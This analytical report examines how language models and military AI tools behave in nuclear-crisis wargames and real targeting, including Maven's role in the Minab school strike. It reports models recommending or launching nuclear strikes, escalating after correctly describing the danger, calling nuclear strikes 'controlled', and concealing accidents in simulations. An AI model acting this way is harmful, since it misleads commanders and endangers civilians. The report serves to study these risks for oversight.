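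The differences could still mislead a staff that uses one model both to advise its own side and to play the enemy. An American planner who asked GLM for recommendations would get a nuclear option 13 per cent of the time when it advised Washington and 28 per cent when it advised Moscow. The planner might conclude that Russia was more than twice as likely to use nuclear weapons and raise *p* accordingly. But the difference might reflect Russian doctrine, or only how GLM's training texts portray Russia.

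Alarming language had less effect than Payne's games might suggest. Some versions of each scenario added that the state's survival was at risk and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models. Given the small effect on GPT-5.2, alarming language alone probably doesn't explain why that model's behaviour changed so much in Payne's games.

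A model's record on escalation is also a poor guide to its advice on related questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it refused to cooperate in about 69 per cent of the arms-control answers. An army that chose Gemini for its restraint in a crisis might get unhelpful advice on negotiating an end to one.

### The same question in Japanese

Touchent found that the language of a question can matter as much as its content. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with another, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model, in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

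| Launch rate, English → Japanese | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

All three Claude models launched less often in Japanese than in English, as did Gemini Pro 3.1 when Alpha was already winning. The other five models launched most of the time in every language, so using Japanese was not enough to restrain them.

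The language in which the model reasons seems to matter most. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason in English about an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs, even though Alpha was winning. When told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt, it launched in 37 per cent. Because the prompt was the same, a bad translation can't be the whole explanation. But adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so even a sentence about the format of the reasoning can have a large effect.

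In Japanese, Claude often mentioned the human toll and the morality of a launch, which the prompt had not. In the English runs with Alpha winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral language may have caused the restraint, or something else may have caused both.

The test reveals little directly about a war between great powers, because Beta cannot retaliate. But it isolates the effect of desperation better than Payne's deadlines do, because the scenarios differ only in who is winning. In English, Claude Opus never launched when Alpha was level or ahead, but launched 90 per cent of the time when Alpha was losing, as the simple model predicts when *D* rises. GPT-5.2 launched every time in all three positions, so not all models respond to losing in the same way.

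The dependence on language could also cause trouble between allies. American and Japanese staffs who ask the same model the same question in their own languages might get different advice and suspect each other of timidity or recklessness.

### Why the results are so far apart

Payne's results differ from those of Jensen and colleagues partly because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. A long game gives a model many chances to cross the nuclear threshold, and crossing it once is enough for the game to count. If a model chose nuclear use in 5 per cent of its turns, it would do so at least once in 56 per cent of games lasting 16 turns.

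In Payne's games, roughly 4 to 11 per cent of the models' approximately 650 choices were limited nuclear use or higher, compared with under 2 per cent in the benchmark. The lower figure counts only the 28 such choices made before the final turn of a game. The upper figure assumes that all 42 final-turn choices, two in each of the 21 games, were also at this level. Some of Payne's cases were threats, which the benchmark counts separately.

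The rest of the gap probably comes from the competitive format of Payne's games. In the benchmark, a model answers one question and nothing happens afterwards. In the games, it is shown its territory shrinking from turn to turn while its opponent escalates, and it is told that one side will win, so the losses from holding back are visible. The score also counts territory but not deaths, which makes nuclear war look better than it is. A side that launched a full nuclear attack could win unless its rival launched one on the same turn. In the simple model, this sets *F*, the harm from a nuclear war the leader starts, far too low.

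GPT-5.2 escalated furthest in Touchent's test. Under the prompt, its leaders expected to win and a launch would bring victory with no retaliation, so it never had to weigh a risk to its own country. The three tests suggest that GPT-5.2 shows restraint when it answers a policy question but not when its instructions define success as winning. Nobody has tested this by changing only the goal.

An officer who asks a chatbot for advice on a crisis is using it much as Jensen and colleagues did. Using a software agent to plan a campaign over many steps, with an objective to achieve by a set date, is closer to Payne's games. Armed forces are moving from chatbots towards such agents, so the low rates in the benchmark are less reassuring than they look.

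### Are people any more cautious?

Wargames played by people are a fairer comparison for the models' rates of nuclear use than the historical record, which Payne uses in calling those rates remarkably high. Human teams used nuclear weapons in two-thirds of the CSIS games on Taiwan, counting electromagnetic pulses, while the models used them in 20 of 21 games by Payne's looser count. The rules, scenarios and players were too different for a precise comparison, but people also use nuclear weapons often when a game's rules allow it and no real lives are at stake.

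*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices with those of students at American universities. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions as the models. Groups of students played four simulations, including one about Taiwan, and the models then received the same briefings and choices. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. The students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the students' choices were more moderate than the models'.

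Solopova and colleagues also found that the models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A commander therefore cannot rely on a recommendation's tone to judge how escalatory it is. In the game that ended in full nuclear war, GPT-5.2 called its planned nuclear strikes "controlled".

A stronger objection is that a model treating a crisis as a game may draw on what people write about winning games, and has no reason to stop because the deaths are fictional. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. In the benchmark, which asked for policy advice and never mentioned a game, models refused only six times in about 380,000 responses and almost never recommended nuclear use. The game framing therefore probably raises the rates. They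 still matter because armed forces also use models in wargames, and officers apply what they learn there to real plans.

None of these studies tested a system that an army uses. Such a system has its own instructions, access to secret documents, and perhaps filters that block certain answers. These could make it more cautious than the underlying model, or less cautious, because an armed force has little use for a planning tool that refuses to discuss attacks. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately.

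The studies also don't cover the newest models of late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models than the ones tested. These may be better at predicting where an escalation leads, but they won't necessarily give better advice. In Payne's games, Claude sometimes described an escalatory spiral accurately and then escalated anyway. Each new model needs to be tested under deadlines, over repeated runs and in several languages before an armed force relies on it.

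### Using models to study escalation

Payne thinks that simulations like his can help planners if researchers first establish where models behave like people and where they don't. His main reason is that language models could play thousands of games, with one detail changed at a time, and try out crises that have never happened, whereas each of the CSIS games needed a room full of people.

Crisis simulations with language models work best for finding dangers that planners have missed. If a model produces a sequence of events, leading from a blocked strait to a nuclear threat, that nobody on the staff had thought of, the staff can examine it themselves, whether or not the model resembles a Chinese general. For example, the models' failure to disclose accidents gives planners a reason to check that their own procedures require someone to tell the enemy about an accident.

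Models are much less useful for estimating how likely a government is to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could not reproduce the differences between individual players, and a decision about nuclear war may depend on one unusual leader. The models that Solopova and colleagues tested also became less like people in the second round, and escalation happens over many rounds. Running ten thousand games would give a precise estimate of how GPT-5.2 behaves, but leaders in Beijing or Moscow might still behave differently.

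A planner could draw opposite lessons from the same games. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight of its games with deadlines and won six, so the planner might put *s*, the chance that nuclear use averts defeat, at 0.75. But opponents backed down after only four of 28 actions at that level, which would put *s* at 0.14. For a leader who counts defeat as a loss of 20 and catastrophe as a loss of 100, the tolerable risk of catastrophe is 0.19 if *s* is 0.75 and 0.04 if *s* is 0.14.

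## How commanders use machine advice

Armed forces that use AI often point out that a person always makes the final decision, but that person can approve a recommendation without judging it. *Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

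In the simple model, trusting a machine too much or too little could start a war. Suppose a leader's pre-emption threshold is 0.20, the leader's own estimate of *p* is 0.10, and an AI system wrongly puts it at 0.35. A leader who takes a weighted average of the two will strike first if the machine's estimate gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. Now suppose a frightened leader with the same threshold puts *p* at 0.35 and the AI system correctly puts it at 0.05. This leader will wait only if the machine's estimate gets more than half of the weight. Telling leaders to trust machines less would therefore prevent some wars and cause others.

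### Why an officer may approve without judging

An officer with one minute to decide can notice that a recommendation is absurd, but cannot check whether the facts behind it are true. More time helps only if the officer has another source to check them against. If a map shows a military base because a database wrongly lists one, the officer could study the map for an hour without finding the error.

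The officer may also be choosing from a list that leaves out the best option. Software that matches weapons to targets can rank five ways to destroy a missile launcher, but it will not suggest leaving the launcher alone unless someone designed it to.

Officers who want to protect their careers may also follow advice that they think is probably wrong. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a machine's recommendation is wrong. If both possible mistakes would do equal harm, the officer should overrule it. But an officer who overrules a correct recommendation takes all the blame, say 10 points, while one who follows a wrong recommendation shares the blame with the software and the procedure, and takes only 2. The expected blame is therefore 4 points for overruling and 1.2 for following. To minimise expected blame, this officer would overrule the machine only when at least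 83 per cent sure that it was wrong.

### The pace of the Iran war

With Maven's help, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. In the first 24 hours they hit more than 1,000, or at least one every 86 seconds on average, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. They made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

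A rate of one target every 4.2 minutes doesn't mean that anyone approved a target in that time, because many teams can work at once and analysts may have studied a fixed site for years before the war. If every target needed two hours of an officer's time, 57 officers working 12-hour shifts could review 342 a day. Maven's share of the work is uncertain. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that it was unclear how, or how much, American forces were using AI tools in Iran.

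Reviewing targets at this pace required many people, and at least one team had far too few. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Central Command's group for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. In 12 hours of work, one person could spend about two minutes on each of 342 targets, or about 43 seconds on each of the first day's 1,000 targets.

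The type of target also matters. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites an April White House count that included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. In a war with China, some such targets might also serve nuclear forces.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Torpey summarises the fullest account of it, which officials gave to Bloomberg.

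The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases listed the whole compound as military. Builders seem to have finished the walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. In 2026, staff fed the old record into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven's output included the site as a recommended target for the first day.

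Work on the target list, which had once taken hours, took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but no civilian-harm team reviewed the location before the missiles were launched.

The original mistake was human. Klare reports that officials told the *New York Times* in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. American forces had made comparable mistakes before Maven became central to their targeting. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026)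 cites a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility.

On the public evidence, Maven carried a wrong record through the process quickly, but did not misread an image or invent a target. Some users took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission, a form of automation bias that can occur even when the software works as designed.

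In a war between great powers, a note lost in the same way could be the one that records a headquarters' nuclear role.

### The Chinese ship

In another case, the error came from the AI itself. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated across the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). American forces prepared to intercept it. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*).

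The incident is the clearest public example of a chatbot's mistake bringing one nuclear power close to a confrontation with another, though the story rests on four anonymous sources. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong, since China could have responded to a boarding with a protest. Officials had time to catch the mistake because the operation needed preparation. They would have had much less time if the report had described a missile about to launch.

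### What experiments show about trust and distrust

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds each and part of the aircraft hidden. In these rounds, they gave an answer, usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

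People who knew least about AI changed their answers after receiving its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often right, and the rates are better evidence of how easily each group was persuaded than of how often it made mistakes.

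In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
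|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

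That comparison probably exaggerates the distrust. The cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, close to the total number in which they would have received AI advice, so the last row seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Cadets scored 77 per cent during practice. If they did as well in the experiment, good advice could have corrected them in about 60 rounds, and they ignored it in roughly half of those. Time pressure may have lowered their scores, in which case they ignored good advice more often than that. Even on this rough estimate, the cadets lost much of the benefit of correct advice.

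The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

These results are encouraging, but the cadets had advantages that a commander in a war might lack. They could check the machine's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features, and they committed to an answer before seeing that advice. An officer who reads an AI summary of China's intentions has no such guide and may see the machine's answer first. The cadets were also students, and no lives were at stake. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar tests on mid-career and senior officers, who might do better or worse.

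People may also check a machine's advice less carefully as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors, so errors get through 2 per cent of the time. If a new version is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but its users relax and catch just 20 per cent of the errors, errors still get through 1.6 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent cut in the machine's errors has reduced the errors that get through by only 20 per cent.

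### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian military aircraft also used the airport. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and helps the crew direct missiles, recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported it as an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The plane did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off the captain, William Rogers, ordered the crew to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

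Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. But that output was less clear than their description suggests. Aegis had the right altitude, but the large screens in the control room did not display it. An operator had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive readings to work out whether the plane was climbing. The Navy's investigators also thought that an operator had probably picked up a military code from a different aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The computer's data were accurate, but the crew misread them, partly because of the display and partly because they expected an attack.

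Rogers also had reason to fear being blamed if he held fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed the ship's captain from command for failing to defend it. The Navy did not punish Rogers for shooting down the airliner.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews made the opposite mistake with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet did not respond to an electronic query that should have identified it as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

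A British inquiry found that the software's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew had incomplete information about nearby aircraft. Ten days later, Patriot radars misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery fired, killing the pilot.

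Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They add that Patriot units customarily defaulted to automated settings. The machine's classification was wrong, and the people with authority over it had little time or information to discover this.

As with warnings of nuclear attack, the crews should also have been suspicious because of the base rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky.

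Training crews to trust their equipment might have saved the passengers on Flight 655, but it helped to kill the crew of the Tornado. Petrov's decision to disbelieve a warning therefore shouldn't be a general rule for officers who doubt a machine. Crews need a way to check whether the officer or the machine is wrong.

### Why extra reviewers may not help

An army could respond to such mistakes by adding reviewers. If three people each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, only 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three look at the same fused picture, one gap in the data can mislead them all. The table shows what happens if the picture completely hides some errors and each reviewer still misses 10 per cent in total.

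| Errors that the shared picture hides from everyone | Errors that all three reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 1% | 1.1% (about 1 in 93) |
| 5% | 5% (1 in 20) |
| 10% | 10% (1 in 10) |

Suppose 1 in 100 of the 13,000 targets in Iran, or 130, had a seriously wrong record. Three independent reviewers would probably catch every error. If all three relied on the same database, they could miss as many as 13, and adding ten more reviewers would not help if they could not see the errors in the database either.

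One reviewer with a different source can catch many more errors. If the shared picture hides 5 per cent of errors, and a fourth reviewer's separate information reveals nine-tenths of those, the share that gets through falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At Minab, someone could have filled this role by checking recent commercial satellite images or searching for the site on Google Maps.

The same reasoning applies to using AI as a reviewer. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and Torpey reports that they have already caught some anomalies. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence. These checks should help when the contradictory evidence is in data the software can search, but they would not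 have found the analyst's note from 2019 if it had stayed in an unconnected system.

Software may also make the same mistake as the people it is checking. In simulated trials by the evaluation company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Taking the majority answer from three runs would raise a 70 per cent error rate to about 78 per cent, if the runs were independent.

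### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The evidence best supports having users check a machine's output independently. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. Merely adding an explanation can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or takes too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

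The evidence for training is weaker. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but they weren't randomly assigned to West Point and differed from the public in other ways, so their training may not explain the gap. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some officers easier to persuade than no introduction. Since the cadets still ignored much of the good advice, training would have to address distrust separately. Crews could practise on cases where the machine is right and their instincts are wrong, as well as the reverse.

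CSET recommends that AI systems for decision-makers include measures of confidence. The cadets responded to an adviser's stated reliability, which suggests that officers would use such measures. But the researchers had made the adviser described as well tested wrong as often as the one described as untested, so the cadets were relying on a label unrelated to accuracy. Officers could make the same mistake in a war if their systems displayed confidence levels from peacetime tests.

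CSET also wants senior decision-makers to help test the systems they will rely on, so they learn to recognise failures. A president or defence minister might have only minutes to weigh a machine's estimate against their own. Neither study tested anyone with experience of such a decision.

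## Signals, threats and delegated decisions

A government that wants to keep a war limited has to convince its enemy of this while they are still fighting. The enemy will pay more attention to what the government's forces do than to what the government says. The government can signal restraint by pausing its attacks, sparing the enemy's capital, warning of a strike, or bringing bombers home where satellites can see them. These signals become harder to send and to read when machines choose the targets or the responses. Machines can also make a threat more frightening, which gives a government a reason to give up control deliberately.

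In the simple model of a leader's choice, visible restraint lowers the enemy's estimate of *p*, the probability that it is about to be struck. An offer of terms gives a losing enemy an alternative to defeat, which raises its threshold for pre-emption. In the CSIS wargames on Taiwan, Cancian and colleagues found that American diplomacy did much more than nuclear brinkmanship to dissuade China teams from using nuclear weapons to rescue a failing invasion.

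A signal is informative if a government with other intentions would be less likely to send it. Suppose an enemy that wants to settle would pause its attacks 60 per cent of the time, and one preparing a bigger attack would do so 20 per cent of the time. If a leader thought the two equally likely and then saw a pause, they should put the chance that the enemy wants to settle at 75 per cent.

People often misread or miss signals even when no machines are involved. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014) describes a simulated war in which China moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to keep them safe. The American players took this as a deliberate show of resolve and sent their missile submarines to sea. China then moved missile submarines into the Bohai Sea, this time as a signal, but the Americans received no intelligence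 about it.

Restraint can also fail to deter an opponent. In the National Security Institute's Taiwan exercise, the human players on the American council decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the mainland. But they also sent ships to run the Chinese blockade and told Beijing that they regarded its attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI council acted more cautiously, and China invaded. One exercise proves little, but it gives reason to doubt that the mildest response is always the safest.

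### What changes when machines decide

A leader who sees the enemy pause or attack may not know whether the enemy's leader chose to do so. Suppose the enemy's strikes are run by software that would stop them half the time for technical reasons, such as lost data. A pause is then likely whatever the enemy wants, so seeing one should raise the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy wants to settle from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

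The same doubt can make an attack less alarming. Suppose a government preparing a nuclear strike would destroy a certain early-warning radar 80 per cent of the time, and one fighting a conventional war would do so 20 per cent of the time. A victim that loses the radar should raise its estimate of *p* from 5 to 17 per cent. If targeting software would mistakenly hit the radar half of the time when the attacker meant to spare it, the estimate should rise to only 7 per cent. But the victim will be reassured only if it believes such mistakes are common, and an attacker who meant to destroy the radar would also blame the software. In Payne's simulated crises, models usually took an opponent's accident for a deliberate act.

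Software may also recommend attacking during a pause in the fighting when it would be better to wait. An enemy that has stopped firing may have ships in port and aircraft on the ground, where they are easy to hit. Suppose a planning system scores an attack during the pause at 80 points, and the same attack a day later, after the enemy has dispersed, at 50. If the system counts only military damage, it will recommend attacking now. But if holding fire for a day has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a settlement worth 200 points, waiting is worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95 points and is the better choice. Someone has to give the system the probability and value of a settlement, because sensors can't measure either.

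RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Johnson similarly argues that decision-support tools will be destabilising if they replace human empathy and intuition. Both claims are judgements rather than measurements, and people can also be poor at reading signals, as the American players were in the 2014 simulation.

Delegation also takes away the chance to hold back after being hit. If a fleet's software must destroy any coastal battery that fires on it, and one battery fires by mistake, the software may strike back before the battery's government can explain. Governments could instead programme restraint, for example by forbidding the software to fire at the mainland. Such a rule might be more reliable than a frightened captain, but the enemy cannot see it and so may not be reassured.

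### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes an early test of these ideas. It was a wargame set in a future East Asian conflict, in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. Machines made many of China's decisions, while people crewed many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on unmanned vehicles. Junichi Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, recounts the game move by move.

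| Move | Response or result |
|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region | The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings | China watches |
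| On AI instructions, one Chinese destroyer blockades one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China turns to unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an unmanned Japanese cargo ship | The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft | The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
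| China fires a full-scale missile attack at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

The one-ship blockade shows how a machine's choice can fail as a signal. The limited blockade might have been a way to apply pressure without escalating much, but the Americans could not work out what it meant. China may then have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship was low-risk, since it killed nobody. The United States and Japan tolerated the loss of the ship, but not the loss of the aircraft as well.

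RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk. The game is weak evidence for this because the two sides differed in both respects, so it does not show whether China's reliance on AI or its crewed submarine mattered more. A drawback of the American and Japanese approach was that it left China to decide when to escalate.

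RAND's summary adds that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but speed plays little part in Fukuda's account. The main causes there are a misunderstood blockade and a willingness to attack unmanned targets, and the side with people in charge was the first to kill anyone.

This was a single game, and other players might have made different choices. Neither China nor the United States had widely deployed such systems in 2020, so the game could show only how people imagined the machines would behave. Real leaders might also delegate less. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects that senior American policymakers would limit the use of autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation.

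### Threatening to let a computer decide

Players in RAND's wargame changed how autonomous their weapons were in order to show resolve. A government could do the same with nuclear weapons. Schelling proposed making a nuclear threat believable by leaving something to chance. An automated launch system would go further, since the prospect of retaliation would not stop it from launching unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

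Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether such a threat would work. They asked British citizens and members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin decides whether to launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

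Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line and said whether Britain should help cross it.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and size | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 people |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
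| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Slightly, but the difference could be chance | Yes, support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was not. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version.

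Only this first sample showed both of the main effects that Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted. Its participants also read the most strongly worded version of the threat, which stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Later versions left that sentence out. Automation made the members of parliament, the most relevant group, more willing to back down, but it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The members also read both versions of the threat, which may have made the contrast more obvious to them than to members of the public, who each read only one.

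Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to have a downside for Russia, because people would see the country as a greater threat and support more military spending. The public samples showed no such effect, perhaps because any nuclear threat was alarming enough.

### Does giving up control pay?

A nine-point gain is small compared with what a leader gives up. Suppose an ordinary threat keeps NATO out half the time. When it fails, the leader launches in one case out of ten, for a loss of 100, and otherwise accepts defeat, for a loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.5 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.5. An automated threat might keep NATO out 59 per cent of the time, but each failure would lead to nuclear war, for an expected loss of 41. The automated threat would be worth making only if it worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

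The case for automation is stronger for a desperate leader. If defeat counts as a loss of 50, the ordinary threat has an expected loss of 27.5, and the automated one is better if it works more than about 73 per cent of the time. A leader who wrongly expected the enemy to give way could be tempted to automate. These figures also leave out false alarms. A system with a one-in-1,000 chance of launching by mistake each day would have about a 3 per cent chance of doing so within a month.

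Pretending to automate would be much safer than doing it. A leader could announce that the system was on, leave it off, and hope to get most of the benefit. The enemy would suspect this, so the leader might need to demonstrate the system or let foreign spies see it working. In the experiment's scenario, Western intelligence confirmed the claim, so the results show the effect of a threat that people had unusually good reason to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim could help by persuading the enemy that the leader had perhaps given up control.

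The other side may not know which action will set off the launch. The trigger for an automated threat is clear if the sensors work perfectly. But if an early-warning system mistakes a reconnaissance plane for a strike aircraft, NATO could keep to Putin's terms and still be attacked. In the model, a government facing such a system would have to raise *p* even if it believed Putin did not want a nuclear war.

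### Perimeter and the people in it

The nearest real example is Perimeter, a Soviet system better known in the West as Dead Hand. It was meant to make sure that the Soviet Union could retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, but they agree that people had to switch it on. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a semi-automatic system that worked in roughly this order:

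1. Someone in authority activates the system during a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
4. If it cannot, authority to launch passes to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

A passage from Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article, reproduced in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, describes another safeguard. The system would shut down if the link to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. On this account, Perimeter determined who could decide to start a nuclear war but did not make that decision itself.

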